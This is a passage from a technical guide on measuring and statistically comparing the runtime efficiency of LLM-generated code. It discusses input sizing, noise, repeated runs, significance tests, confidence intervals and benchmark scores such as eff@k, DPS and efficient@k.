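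A single input size may not suit all the programs in a comparison. Suppose a third program joins the two in the first example and takes 100 ns × 2ⁿ. At n = 32 it needs about 7 minutes, so a search that stops when any solution reaches the limit, as EvalPerf's does, would stop there. At that size the quadratic and linear programs do only 51 and 6 microseconds of work, a difference that would be hard to measure. At n = 100,000 the linear program would finish easily, but the other two would time out and look equally slow.

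Qiu and colleagues address this in Enamel by testing each program at several levels. Level 0 has small inputs that check correctness, and levels 1 to 3 have increasingly large ones with the same time limit. A program that exceeds the limit at one level skips the rest. For the nth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the previous two, the levels are:

| Level | Largest n | An algorithm that can pass |
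|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Plain recursion, with exponential growth |
| 1 | 30 | A loop with about n steps |
| 2 | 9,000 | Repeated squaring of a matrix, with about log n steps |
| 3 | 10,000 | A doubling formula, also with about log n steps but less work in each |

A human expert chose the input sizes and wrote the input generators for 142 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, leaving out those that take the same time for any input. The expert started with generators from ChatGPT and added special cases and worst cases where the task had any. On these tests, 11 of HumanEval's own solutions gave wrong answers and 34 exceeded the time limit, so a solution that is adequate on small inputs can be a poor baseline on large ones.

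In a case study on prime numbers, Qiu and colleagues compared random inputs with the expert's. They scored two programs on a scale where the reference solution gets 1. One program was correct but slow. The other used the Fermat test, a fast check that wrongly accepts a few numbers as prime, such as 561. The slow program's score fell from 0.91 on random inputs to 0.17 on the expert's, and the incorrect program's fell from 1.25 to 0. This single task was chosen to show the problem, but it shows how much a good score can depend on weak inputs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the expert's work is hard to extend to thousands of tasks.

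### Estimating growth from several sizes

With measurements at several sizes, a researcher can estimate the growth itself. If the time is T = c × nᵏ, then

log T = log c + k × log n

so a plot of log T against log n is a straight line with slope k. For two sizes, the slope is log(T₂/T₁) / log(n₂/n₁). If a tenfold larger input takes a hundred times as long, the slope is 2 and growth is quadratic. With more sizes, the researcher can fit a line, but the slope of each step should be calculated too, because several effects bend the line.

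Start-up time makes growth look slower than it is. With their 20 ms of start-up, the two programs from the first example have these slopes:

| Step in n | Quadratic program | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.86 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2.00 | 0.26 |

Over the first two increases in input size, the linear-time program seems to take the same time. Subtracting the time for an empty run helps only if that estimate is accurate, as with memory overhead. Starting the clock inside the process, after start-up, avoids this problem.

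Cache limits can make a program's running time appear to grow faster than the work it does. Suppose a linear program takes 1 ns per element when its data fits in the cache and 4 ns when it doesn't. If the data outgrows the cache between 1 million and 10 million elements, the running time rises from 1 ms to 40 ms, a log-log slope of 1.6. The slope returns to 1 at larger sizes. A slope calculated from instruction counts would stay near 1 throughout, so comparing the two slopes can reveal the cause.

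A logarithmic factor changes the slope only slightly. For n log n, the slope is 1.12 between n = 1,000 and n = 10,000, and 1.07 between 1 million and 10 million. If each measured time has a CV of 5%, the standard deviation of the slope is 0.03 for two sizes a factor of ten apart and 0.10 for two sizes a factor of two apart. A single doubling therefore cannot distinguish n log n from n, and even over a wider range n log n looks much like n^1.1.

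A single step can also take longer as n grows. Python integers have no fixed maximum size, and the 10,000th Fibonacci number has 2,090 digits. Adding longer numbers takes more time, so the slope for a simple Fibonacci loop eventually rises above 1, even though the number of additions is proportional to n.

Qiu and colleagues doubt that curve fitting can identify growth in general, because a high-degree polynomial is hard to tell from an exponential in practice. For example, n¹² and 2^(1.2n) both grow 4,096-fold between n = 10 and n = 20. A measurement at n = 15 would help in principle, since on a log-log plot the polynomial has a slope of 12 both before and after that point, while the exponential's slope rises from 10.3 to 14.5. But start-up time also makes slopes rise with n, and such programs soon reach a time limit. The objection matters less when separating linear from quadratic growth,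 which is a more common task and allows a much wider range of input sizes.

A slope describes only the kind of input that produced it. For the quicksort that picks the first element as its pivot, the number of comparisons on lists of 1,000 to 10,000 numbers has a slope of about 1.15 if the numbers are in random order and 2 if they are in reverse order. The reported result therefore needs to describe the inputs, as in "quadratic on reversed lists of 1,000 to 10,000 numbers".

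### Are extreme inputs realistic?

One objection to stress inputs is that they favor code that does well at work few users need. In the first example, if an application calls the function a million times with n = 3 in a process that is already running, the quadratic program takes 0.45 seconds and the linear one 0.60. A benchmark with only large inputs would rank the linear program first, even though it is slower for this application. Code that performs well on large inputs may also be longer and harder to maintain.

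The strength of the objection depends on the task. Few applications need the 10,000th Fibonacci number, but large primes are ordinary inputs for a primality test, and sorted or reversed lists are common in real data. A public web service may also receive inputs designed to slow it down, so its worst case within the permitted input size matters even if it is rare.

Stress inputs make differences in growth large enough to detect, but a detectable difference may not matter to users. A 2,500-fold speedup at n = 10,000 is evidence that the linear-time program's runtime grows more slowly, but it does not predict the speedup at n = 10.

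Combining both kinds of input in one score hides this distinction. Enamel gives levels 1, 2 and 3 weights of 3, 3 and 4. When Qiu and colleagues varied the weight of level 1 from 1 to 5, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.428 to 0.498, although its programs stayed the same. A researcher can avoid this by reporting the results separately, as in this table for the two programs without start-up time:

| Inputs | n | Quadratic baseline | Linear program | Speedup |
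|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for application A | 3 | 0.45 µs | 0.60 µs | 0.75 |
| Typical for application B | 10 | 5 µs | 2 µs | 2.5 |
| Stress | 10,000 | 5 s | 2 ms | 2,500 |

The following rule covers both kinds of input:

- Take typical inputs from recorded use if possible, or otherwise from the range in the task description, and state their sizes.
- For stress inputs, state the size, the method that produced them and the programs that the method used. Give the number of runs that reached the time limit.
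- Report a separate speedup for each set and do not average them. If the faster program changes with size, give the approximate crossover point.

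## Planning repeated runs and testing a difference

Larger inputs widen the gap between two programs, but every measurement still contains noise. The researcher has to decide how many runs to make and how large a gap must be to count as a real difference. A good starting point is an A/A test, which compares a program with itself.

### Running an A/A test

The researcher makes two copies of the baseline, labels one "generated", and compares them using the procedure planned for the real comparison, including its number of runs, fresh processes and alternating order. This gives one measured speedup whose true value is 1. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure, preferably on different days, so that the repetitions include whatever may change between real comparisons.

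Averaging the logarithms of these speedups is best, because equal gains and losses then cancel out. If the average is clearly different from zero, the set-up is biased, perhaps by the order of the runs. The spread shows how large a difference noise alone can produce. With a CV of 5% and ten independent runs of each copy, the log speedup has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(2/10), or 0.022, so about 95% of A/A speedups lie between 0.96 and 1.04. A measured speedup of 1.03 would not be worth claiming on such a machine. If the observed spread is wider than this formula predicts, the runs are not independent or something changes between sessions, and the researcher should use the observed spread.

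Nineteen A/A comparisons are enough for a simple test at the 5% level. If the generated program is as fast as the baseline and equally noisy, the real comparison is a twentieth draw from the same distribution, so the chance that its ratio lies further from 1 than all the others is 1 in 20.

To be found reliably, a true difference must be larger than the smallest difference worth claiming. If a program's true speedup is exactly at that threshold, the measured speedup will exceed it only half the time. For the measured difference to exceed the threshold in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, or 6% in this example.

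Henning and colleagues ran the same unchanged stream-processing application throughout, so their measurements come close to a large A/A test. When each repetition had its own newly created cluster, the median of five runs lay between 3.5% below and 3.6% above the long-term mean in 95% of cases. For nine runs, the range was 2.6% below to 2.8% above. Comparing two medians adds the noise of both, so in an A/A test with nine runs per side, the difference between them would spread over roughly ±3.8%. Going from three runs to nine reduced the error by a factor of about 1.7, close to the √3 expected from independent measurements.

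### Minimum, median, mean and trimmed mean

Suppose a researcher runs two programs five times each and gets these invented runtimes, sorted from fastest to slowest:

- Baseline: 100, 102, 103, 105 and 130 ms
- Generated program: 94, 96, 98, 101 and 104 ms

The speedup depends on how the researcher summarises the runs. The trimmed mean here leaves out the fastest and slowest run of each program.

| Summary | Baseline | Generated program | Speedup | Assumption about noise |
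|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 100 ms | 94 ms | 1.06 | Disturbances only add time, and at least one run largely escapes them |
| Median | 103 ms | 98 ms | 1.05 | More than half of the runs are typical |
| Mean | 108 ms | 98.6 ms | 1.10 | Slow runs are part of the cost and occur at their usual rate |
| Trimmed mean | 103.3 ms | 98.3 ms | 1.05 | The most extreme runs are accidents |

The single run of 130 ms accounts for about half of the speedup in the means.

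Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, argue for summarizing repeated timings by their minimum. In their model, a measured time is the program's undisturbed time plus delays from causes such as interrupts and cache misses. The delays are never negative, so the fastest run has the smallest error. They assume the researcher has already controlled changes in clock frequency, which can also speed a program up. To compare the minimum with other summaries, they ran repeated trials of 10,000 measurements each on a short function written in Julia. The timings fell into two clusters, and the mean, median and trimmed mean moved between them from trial to trial, while the minimum did not.

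The minimum runtime can mislead when a program's own behaviour varies. *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout, 2007) compared five garbage collectors by running a Java database benchmark 30 times with each. The best run with the SemiSpace collector was clearly faster than the best with GenCopy, but only because SemiSpace had at least one very fast run among many slower ones. The 95% confidence intervals of the two means overlapped. The best runs with GenCopy and another collector, CopyMS, were about equal, although GenCopy was significantly faster on average.

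These results conflict less than they seem to. The minimum removes irrelevant noise when the machine causes the slow runs, but it hides delays that users experience when the program causes them, as with a randomised algorithm or a garbage collector. For deterministic generated functions that compute without waiting, the minimum or median is usually reasonable. The mean suits a service that will run the program many times, where the total runtime matters.

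Comparing minimum times also requires equal numbers of runs, because the minimum keeps falling as runs are added. With normal noise and a CV of 5%, the fastest of 30 runs is on average about 5% faster than the fastest of five. A harness that timed the baseline five times and the generated program 30 times would report a speedup of about 1.05 even if the programs were identical.

Researchers also disagree about outliers. Georges and colleagues advise examining them and discarding any caused by an outside event, while Chen and Revels warn that automatic removal can distort the distribution. It is defensible to remove the 130 ms run because the log shows a backup job at that moment, but removing it only because it is slow would favour the baseline.

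### A test, an effect size and an interval

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the runtimes. Five runs of each program form 25 pairs, and the baseline is slower in 21 of them. If the programs were identical and the runs independent, all 252 ways of dividing the ten runtimes into two groups of five would be equally likely. In 12 of them the baseline is slower in at least 21 pairs, so p = 12/252 = 0.048.

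This is a one-sided test, which looks only for a speedup. Testing for a difference in either direction doubles p to 0.095, above the usual threshold, so a researcher must choose between the two tests before seeing the data. Changing the 130 ms run to 1,300 ms would leave p the same. This protects the test from outliers, but it also means that p does not measure the size of the difference.

*Cliff's delta* is the chance that a run of one program exceeds a run of the other, minus the reverse chance. Here it is 21/25 − 4/25, or 0.68. Le and colleagues call a delta below 0.147 negligible, below 0.33 small, below 0.474 medium and anything higher large, so 0.68 is large. But delta measures how consistently one program's runs exceed the other's, not how much time the faster program saves. If every baseline run took between 100.0 and 100.01 ms and every generated run between 99.9 and 99.91 ms, delta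 would be 1, its highest value, even though the speedup would be only about 1.001.

Delta is also closely tied to significance. With 30 runs of each program, a one-sided Mann-Whitney test reaches p < 0.05 only if delta is at least about 0.25. A significant result is therefore never labelled "negligible", so the label does not screen out significant but tiny differences in runtime or memory.

A *bootstrap interval* gives a range of speedups compatible with the data. The computer randomly draws five runtimes from the five baseline runs with replacement, so some may appear several times and others not at all. It does the same for the generated program, then divides one median by the other to get a speedup. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the speedups as the interval. For medians of five values, the probabilities are easy to calculate exactly, which gives an interval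 from 0.99 to 1.33.

The upper end is high because about 6% of the baseline resamples contain the 130 ms run at least three times, which makes 130 ms the median. With so few runs, the bootstrap is coarse and can be badly wrong, but it shows that these data cannot distinguish a speedup of 1.01 from one of 1.2. The p-value of 0.048 and the "large" delta obscure this uncertainty.

Kalibera and Jones (2013), in *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time*, recommend reporting an interval for the speedup instead of a significance test, since a test with enough runs will find almost any difference significant. With a CV of 5%, about 39,000 runs of each program would usually reveal a difference of 0.1%. In their survey of 122 papers from 2011, 65 reported ratios of execution times and only three attempted an interval for them. They use a formula by Fieller that needs only the two means and their standard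 errors. If the intervals for the two means have relative half-widths e and e′, both below about 10%, the half-width for the ratio is approximately

ratio × √(e² + e′²)

Checking whether the two separate 95% intervals overlap is simpler, but it is stricter than a test at the 5% level. When two programs are equally noisy, intervals that only just fail to overlap correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so this check misses many real differences.

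### Where the advice of 30 runs comes from

Le and colleagues ran each program 30 times in their audit and cite a 2011 paper by Arcuri and Briand for the advice to make at least 30 runs. Older statistical practice also uses this number. Georges and colleagues explain that the mean of many independent measurements is approximately normal whatever the shape of the noise, and that "many" typically means 30 or more. With fewer than 30 measurements, they replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which allows for a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

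Under Student's t, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean with five runs and 2.05 with 30, compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution. The multiplier falls gradually as runs are added, so 30 is not a threshold. Precision depends much more on the noise. For two equally noisy programs with 30 independent runs each, the speedup is uncertain by about ±0.5% if the CV is 1%, ±2.5% if it is 5% and ±10% if it is 20%.

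Kalibera and Jones also suggest 30 repetitions, or 20 if 30 isn't possible, but for a pilot experiment that measures the noise. The pilot results then determine how many runs the real experiment needs. One of their Java benchmarks, lusearch9, needed 548 executions to estimate a mean to within 2.5%, while many C benchmarks needed no more than five for a precision of 0.5%.

The formulas also assume that runs are independent, but runs within a session often aren't. When Chen and Revels averaged 10,000 measurements at a time, the averages of two of their four benchmarks still jumped between two values, and two drifted upwards. If the noise in consecutive runs has a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, 30 runs carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Kalibera and Jones check for dependence by plotting each runtime against the previous one. Any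 pattern that disappears when they shuffle the runs is a sign of dependence.

Independent runs within one session don't measure variation between sessions. On one platform, lusearch9 varied by only 3% between iterations within an execution, but by 30% between executions. A researcher who started the program once and timed 30 iterations would get a narrow interval, but the figure might change by 30% the next time the program started. Kalibera and Jones therefore insist on repeating the experiment at the highest level that varies randomly. Results can also vary between machines. Sestoft warns that a very simple method may take quite different times on different hardware, even if the standard deviation on each machine is low.

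### Tasks, programs, runs and machines

A comparison of two models or prompts involves four levels of variation:

| Level | What changes | What repetition at this level helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The momentary state of the machine | The runtime of one program on one machine |
| Programs | The model's random choices | The usual result of a prompt on one task |
| Tasks | The problem to solve | The difference between prompts on tasks of this kind |
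| Machines | Processor, memory and neighbours | Whether the difference holds elsewhere |

In this invented example, a researcher compares two prompts on one task. The natural logarithm of the runtime has a standard deviation of 0.30 between programs from the same prompt and 0.05 between runs of the same program. With m programs and r runs of each, the variance of a prompt's mean is

(0.30² + 0.05²/r) / m

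The last column of the table gives the smallest measured speedup between the prompts that would differ significantly from 1.

| Programs per prompt | Runs of each program | Total runs per prompt | Variance of the mean | Smallest significant speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.00925 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.00901 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.00463 | 1.21 |

Going from one run per program to 30 cuts the variance by 2.6%, while doubling the number of programs halves it. The extra 290 runs measure the same ten programs more precisely, but most of the uncertainty comes from which ten programs the model happened to write.

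Treating the 300 runs as 300 independent observations would give a standard error of 0.018 instead of the correct 0.095, making the interval more than five times too narrow. An A/A test at the level of programs reveals this mistake. The researcher samples two separate sets of ten programs from the same prompt and compares them as if they came from different prompts. If far more than 5% of such comparisons are significant, the analysis is wrong.

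Kalibera and Jones derive the best number of repetitions at each level from the variances and the costs. For runs within programs, their formula becomes

r = √((cost of a new program / cost of a run) × (variance between runs / variance between programs))

rounded up. In the example, this is the square root of the cost ratio divided by 6, so one run per program is best unless generating and testing a new program costs more than 36 runs. For lusearch9, the same method gives one iteration per execution. For another Java benchmark, bloat6, which varied by 14% between iterations but only 2.7% between executions, it gives ten.

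The number of tasks matters for the same reason. Suppose the true log difference between the prompts also varies between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the researcher can measure 100 programs per prompt. Ten programs on each of ten tasks give a standard error of 0.076 for the average difference, while one program on each of 100 tasks gives 0.047. A few tasks should still have several programs, because otherwise the researcher cannot tell variation between programs from variation between tasks.

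Differences between machines can cause an error that more programs, runs or tasks don't remove. If all programs from one prompt run on a machine that takes 10% longer, the log difference shifts by 0.095. Melis (2026), in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, shows that even on one computer a program's average runtime can stay biased, because the computer's state depends on earlier events. For example, room temperature affects how fast the processor can run, so repeated runs on one afternoon may not represent runs on a cold morning. He therefore recommends estimating only differences between programs in the same experiment, where a shift common to both cancels out.

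A shift that differs between the conditions does not cancel. If one prompt tends to produce programs that use large tables, its programs will slow down more on a machine with a small cache. If the log difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 between machines, a study on one machine cannot reduce its standard error for machines in general below 0.05. Using four machines lowers this limit to 0.025.

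### Pairing by task and correcting for many comparisons

Runtimes can differ a hundredfold between tasks, which can hide a consistent difference between prompts. Suppose prompt A's programs take 1, 2, 4, ..., 512 ms on ten tasks, and prompt B's take 20% less time on each. A Mann-Whitney test on the two sets of ten runtimes gives a one-sided p of about 0.37, because most of the variation comes from the tasks.

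*Pairing* removes that variation by comparing the prompts within each task. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the ten differences by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones. B is faster on all ten tasks here, so the one-sided p is 1/1,024. Le and colleagues use this test on each task's average runtimes when they compare whole benchmarks. Differences in milliseconds give the slowest tasks the highest ranks, while differences in log runtime rank tasks by speedup.

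Testing each of 100 tasks separately at a threshold of 0.05 also produces about five false alarms if no task has a real difference. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0005. A Mann-Whitney test with five runs of each program cannot reach this threshold, because even complete separation gives a one-sided p of 1/252, or about 0.004. Reaching it takes at least seven runs of each. If the question is about the prompts in general, a single test on the 100 paired differences needs no correction.

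The same problem arises with several models. Five models form ten pairs, and ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. To compare all pairs, Georges and colleagues use Tukey's HSD test, which limits this risk across the whole set. Melis needs fewer comparisons because he looks only for the fastest program. With five programs and an overall confidence of 95%, he picks a winner only if he can be 98.75% confident in each of its four comparisons that it is no slower than the other program. If no program qualifies, he does not pick a winner.

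### Showing that two programs are about equally fast

A non-significant result does not show equal speed. The two-sided test on the five-run dataset gave p = 0.095, but the interval included a speedup of 1.33. Fewer or noisier runs make a non-significant result more likely, so treating one as proof of equal speed would make careless experiments more likely to reach that conclusion.

Before measuring, the experimenter should choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Kalibera and Jones's technical report, *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020), gives the example of a researcher who cares only about differences above 3%, and so concludes that two systems differ only if the whole confidence interval for their ratio lies below 0.97 or above 1.03. Two systems can be called equivalent if the whole interval lies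 between these limits. A 90% interval is common for this purpose because it limits the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence to 5%.

| Interval for the speedup | Conclusion with a 3% margin |
|---|---|
| 1.05 to 1.12 | Faster by more than the margin |
| 1.01 to 1.08 | Faster, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 1.005 to 1.025 | Faster, but by too little to matter |
| 0.99 to 1.02 | Equivalent within the margin |
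| 0.99 to 1.33 | Undecided |

Showing that two programs are equivalent can take more runs than detecting a large difference. If the programs are equally fast and the CV is 5%, about 50 independent runs of each give an 80% chance of showing that their runtimes differ by less than 3%.

### A protocol for comparing two prompts or two models

1. Before measuring, choose the metric, the summary of repeated runs and the equivalence margin. Decide whether the test is one-sided.
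2. Run at least 19 A/A comparisons of one program on the machine. If their spread is wider than the margin, improve the set-up, enlarge the inputs or plan more runs.
3. Do a pilot with about ten tasks, five programs per task from each condition and five runs of each program. Estimate the variance at each level and use it to divide the budget. Include as many tasks as possible.
4. Sample the same number of programs per task from both conditions, with the same sampling settings. Remove those that fail the correctness tests, compare runtimes only on tasks where both conditions have a correct program, and report how many tasks drop out.
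5. Time the programs from both conditions in the same session and in random order. Repeat the measurements on at least one other type of machine.
6. For each task, summarise the runs of each program, take logarithms and average over the programs. Subtract one condition from the other, which leaves one difference per task.
7. If some runs reached the time limit, repeat the analysis with those runs set to the limit and then to ten times the limit. If the conclusion changes, the data cannot support it.
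8. Calculate a bootstrap interval by resampling whole tasks, each with all its programs and runs. Convert the average difference and the interval back to a speedup.
9. Compare the interval with the margin and report the result as faster, slower, equivalent or undecided. With more than two conditions, correct for the number of comparisons.
10. Give the result for each machine separately, and publish the individual runtimes with their task, program, run and machine.

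## Turning measurements into a score for a model

To rank models, a benchmark has to combine measurements from many tasks into one score per model. The choice of formula can change the ranking even when every measurement is accurate. It also determines how much noise matters, because some formulas turn a tiny difference in runtime into a large difference in score.

### Averaging speedups

Liu and colleagues give an example with 100 tasks. Model A's programs take twice as long as model B's on 99 tasks but run 100 times faster on the last one. A's speedup over B is therefore 0.5 on 99 tasks and 100 on one, with an arithmetic mean of 1.495. By this average, A writes faster code, although its programs are slower on almost every task. B's mean speedup over A is 1.98, so each model appears faster than the other.

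The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the speedups and converts the result back:

exp((99 × ln 0.5 + ln 100) / 100) = 0.527

Swapping the roles now gives exactly the reciprocal. The repository-level benchmark SWE-fficiency uses the harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of the inverse speedups.

| Average | A over B | B over A | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.495 | 1.980 | The ratio of total times if the tested model's programs all take equally long |
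| Geometric | 0.527 | 1.897 | The typical factor by which runtime differs on a task |
| Harmonic | 0.505 | 0.669 | The ratio of total times if the baseline's programs all take equally long |

None of the three predicts the total time for a real workload, where some tasks run more often or take longer than others. Someone who knows that workload can add up the times and divide the totals. The geometric mean is usually the best choice for a general comparison of two models because no single task dominates it.

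Measurement errors also affect the averages differently. If noise raises the speedup on the last task from 100 to 110, the arithmetic mean rises from 1.495 to 1.595. The same 10% error on any other task raises it by only 0.0005. Either error changes the geometric mean by about 0.1%.

### Runs that reach the time limit

A geometric mean of speedups requires a value for every program, but a censored run, one stopped at the time limit, gives only an upper bound on the speedup. Suppose the baseline takes 1 second and the limit is 10 seconds. A program that would take 100 seconds has a true speedup of 0.01, but a harness that records its time as 10 seconds gives it 0.1. A program that would take a day also gets 0.1. Leaving out censored runs is worse, because it removes the slowest programs from the average.

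Qiu and colleagues designed Enamel's score so that it does not depend on how far a program exceeds the limit. At each level of input size, a correct program scores

max(0, T − t) / (T − t*)

where t is its time on the slowest test of that level, t* is the reference solution's slowest time there, and T is the limit. A program that matches the reference scores 1, and one that reaches the limit scores 0, whatever its true runtime. The limit for each task is twice the reference solution's slowest time at any level. The task score is the average over the three levels, with weights of 3, 3 and 4, and an incorrect program scores 0.

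This invented task has a time limit of 2 seconds. The last column shows the same weighted average for ordinary speedups, with each censored run counted as taking 2 seconds.

| Program | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Enamel score | Speedup score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1 | 1 |
| P | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 1.2 s | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Q | 0.4 s | 1.1 s | Over 2 s | 0.45 | 0.49 |
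| R | 1.1 s | Over 2 s | Skipped | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| S (incorrect) | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Program R gets more than twice as much credit from the speedup score, mostly for the two levels it never finished. The reference takes half the time limit at level 3, so any program that times out there still gets a speedup of 0.5.

### From program scores to eff@k

The usual measure of correctness is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from a model is correct. If a correct program scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, pass@k equals the expected highest score among the k programs. Qiu and colleagues replace these correctness scores with efficiency scores and call the expected highest score *eff@k*.

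A researcher who has sampled P, Q, R and S can estimate eff@1 by averaging their scores, which gives 0.38. For eff@2, there are six possible pairs. P is the best program in three of them, Q in two and R in one, so the estimate is

(3 × 0.92 + 2 × 0.447 + 1 × 0.15) / 6 = 0.63

In general, the researcher sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The score in position r is the highest in a group of k only if the other k − 1 members come from the r − 1 positions below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate is

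eff@k = sum over r from k to n of e₍r₎ × C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where e₍r₎ is the score in position r. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks.

Using every possible group makes the estimate much steadier than sampling k programs once and taking the best. Qiu and colleagues prove that its variance is at most k/n times the variance of the single-sample method. In their test with Llama 3 70B and 100 samples, the standard deviation for k = 10 fell from 0.25 to 0.08. This variation comes from which programs the model happens to generate, so timing each program more often would not reduce it.

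The ranking of models can depend on k. Llama 3 70B had an eff@1 of 0.438, ahead of Phind Code Llama V2 at 0.372, but its eff@100 was 0.575, behind Phind Code Llama V2 at 0.723. Eff@1 matters to someone who uses a model's first answer, and eff@100 to someone who can generate a hundred programs and test them all.

Near the time limit, noise changes eff@k only gradually. If a program's time at level 3 of the invented task rises from 1.95 to 2.05 seconds, its score at that level falls by 0.05. An error in the reference's time is more serious because it affects every model. If the reference's measured time at level 3 is 5% too high, the limit rises too, and P's score at that level goes from 0.80 to 0.86. Noise also inflates eff@k for larger k, because the best of k scores tends to be one that noise has raised. If noise gives the scores of ten equally fast programs a standard deviation of 0.02,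 the best score will be about 0.03 too high on average. To limit such errors, Qiu and colleagues run each test six times and take the median of the averages of all pairs of runs, which a single slow run barely affects.

The time limit also affects the score. Raising it from 1.5 to 3.5 times the reference's slowest time increased GPT-4 Turbo's eff@1 from 0.421 to 0.541, so scores with different limits are not comparable.

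### How eff@k changes a ranking

Qiu and colleagues ranked the same models by eff@1 and by speedup, counting each censored run as taking exactly the time limit when they computed speedup. GPT-4 came second by eff@1 but fourth by speedup, behind Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. They call the two rankings very different and attribute the change to censored runs.

Among the top twelve models, however, the only changes are three pairs swapping places. Each pair had similar eff@1 scores, with gaps of 0.046, 0.022 and 0.002. The largest gap corresponds to about six and a half perfect scores out of 142 tasks, with one program per task. The two scores also differ in more than their treatment of time limits. Enamel's score uses the slowest test at each level and cannot exceed 2, while the speedup score averages over all tests and has no upper bound. A fairer test of the explanation would keep the speedup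 formula and change only the value assigned to censored runs. The direction of the error is still certain, because recording a timed-out run at the time limit can only make slow code look faster.

### Differential Performance Score

EvalPerf scores a program by its position among known solutions. Liu and colleagues group solutions with similar instruction counts and keep the slowest in each group as a reference. They assign each reference the percentage of all solutions that belong to its group or a slower one. A new program's *Differential Performance Score* (DPS) is the percentage assigned to the fastest reference it beats, or 0 if it beats none. A normalised version ignores the sizes of the groups, so a program that beats only the two slowest of four references scores 50.

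| Group | Solutions | Cost of the reference | DPS for beating it | Normalised DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 million instructions | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 400 million | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 million | 90 | 75 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 million | 100 | 100 |

In this invented task, programs that need 350 million and 101 million instructions both score 60, although the second is more than three times as efficient. A program that needs 99 million scores 90. No program can score above 100, so a task stops distinguishing between models once they all reach the fastest group.

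The choice between the two versions can change which model comes first. When each model was scored on the tasks it solved, GPT-4 Turbo's best DPS was 91.5 and DeepSeekCoder-6.7B's was 89.9. In the normalised version, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B scored 81.4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.7.

Noise matters most when a generated program is nearly identical to a reference. The groups lie at least 20% apart, so few programs are likely to be slightly slower than a reference, but many may be equally fast. An exact copy of the third reference would score 60 or 90 depending on which of the two had the lower measurement. Placing the boundary in the middle of the gap between groups would avoid this. With 121 tasks, a 30-point change on one task moves a model's average by only about 0.25 points.

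### The check on four machines

Liu and colleagues calculated the scores of three models on two desktop computers, a workstation and a server.

| Model | DPS, lowest to highest | Normalised DPS, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-70B | 78.8 to 79.4 | 75.1 to 75.9 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 85.4 to 85.6 | 78.4 to 78.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.9 to 90.7 | 79.8 to 79.9 |

Across the four machines, the coefficient of variation was at most 0.4% and the models ranked in the same order. An average can be this steady even if scores on individual tasks are not. GPT-4's DPS had a standard deviation of about 0.36 points, but if changes on different tasks were independent, its score on a single task could have varied by about 4 points. All four machines have x86 processors, so the check does not cover ARM.

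Liu and colleagues credit the stability to both relative scoring and instruction counts, but they did not test the two separately. Each should remove a different source of variation:

| | Raw measurement | Position among references |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Changes with noise and with the speed of the machine | Noise remains, but a slowdown shared by all programs cancels out |
| Instruction count | Little noise, but the count depends on the processor and libraries | Little noise, and a change shared by all programs cancels out |

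Repeated instruction counts in EvalPerf differed by a few hundred at most, while most of its computations take billions of instructions. Noise within a machine should therefore hardly affect the scores, and relative scoring is probably the main reason results from different machines are comparable. To measure how much relative scoring contributes, a researcher could time the same programs and references on the four machines and calculate the DPS from those times.

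In Mercury, Du and colleagues scored two DeepSeekCoder models by relative runtime on a quarter, a half and a whole processor core, and report that the scores stayed consistent. This is some evidence that relative scores can be stable without instruction counts. All three settings used the same type of processor, so they are a better test of a slowdown shared by all programs than of a hardware change that affects some programs more than others.

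### efficient@k

Peng and colleagues use a stricter criterion in COFFE. A program counts only if it is correct and needs fewer instructions than the best solution supplied with the task. If c of n sampled programs meet both conditions, then

efficient@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the tasks. The fraction is the probability that a random group of k programs contains none that count. Suppose six of ten programs are correct and two of those beat the best solution. Then efficient@1 is 0.2, and efficient@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. For comparison, pass@3 is 0.97.

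This score gives every win the same credit, however small. If the best solution needs 1,000 million instructions and a generated one needs 999.9 million, the saving is 0.01%. At 3 GHz and one instruction per cycle, that is 33 microseconds out of a third of a second, which no user would notice. But instruction counts have a CV of about 0.005%, and averaging ten measurements of each program reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.002%. The generated program would therefore win almost every time and receive the same credit as one that runs ten times faster. With wall-clock time and a CV of 5%, it would win about half the time.

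Even with instruction counts, noise decides whether an exact copy of the best solution beats the original. This matters because models may well have seen solutions to popular tasks during training. Requiring a saving of at least 5%, for example, would help. Noise would still decide the result for programs close to the threshold, but copies would no longer be among them, and every win would represent a difference worth having.

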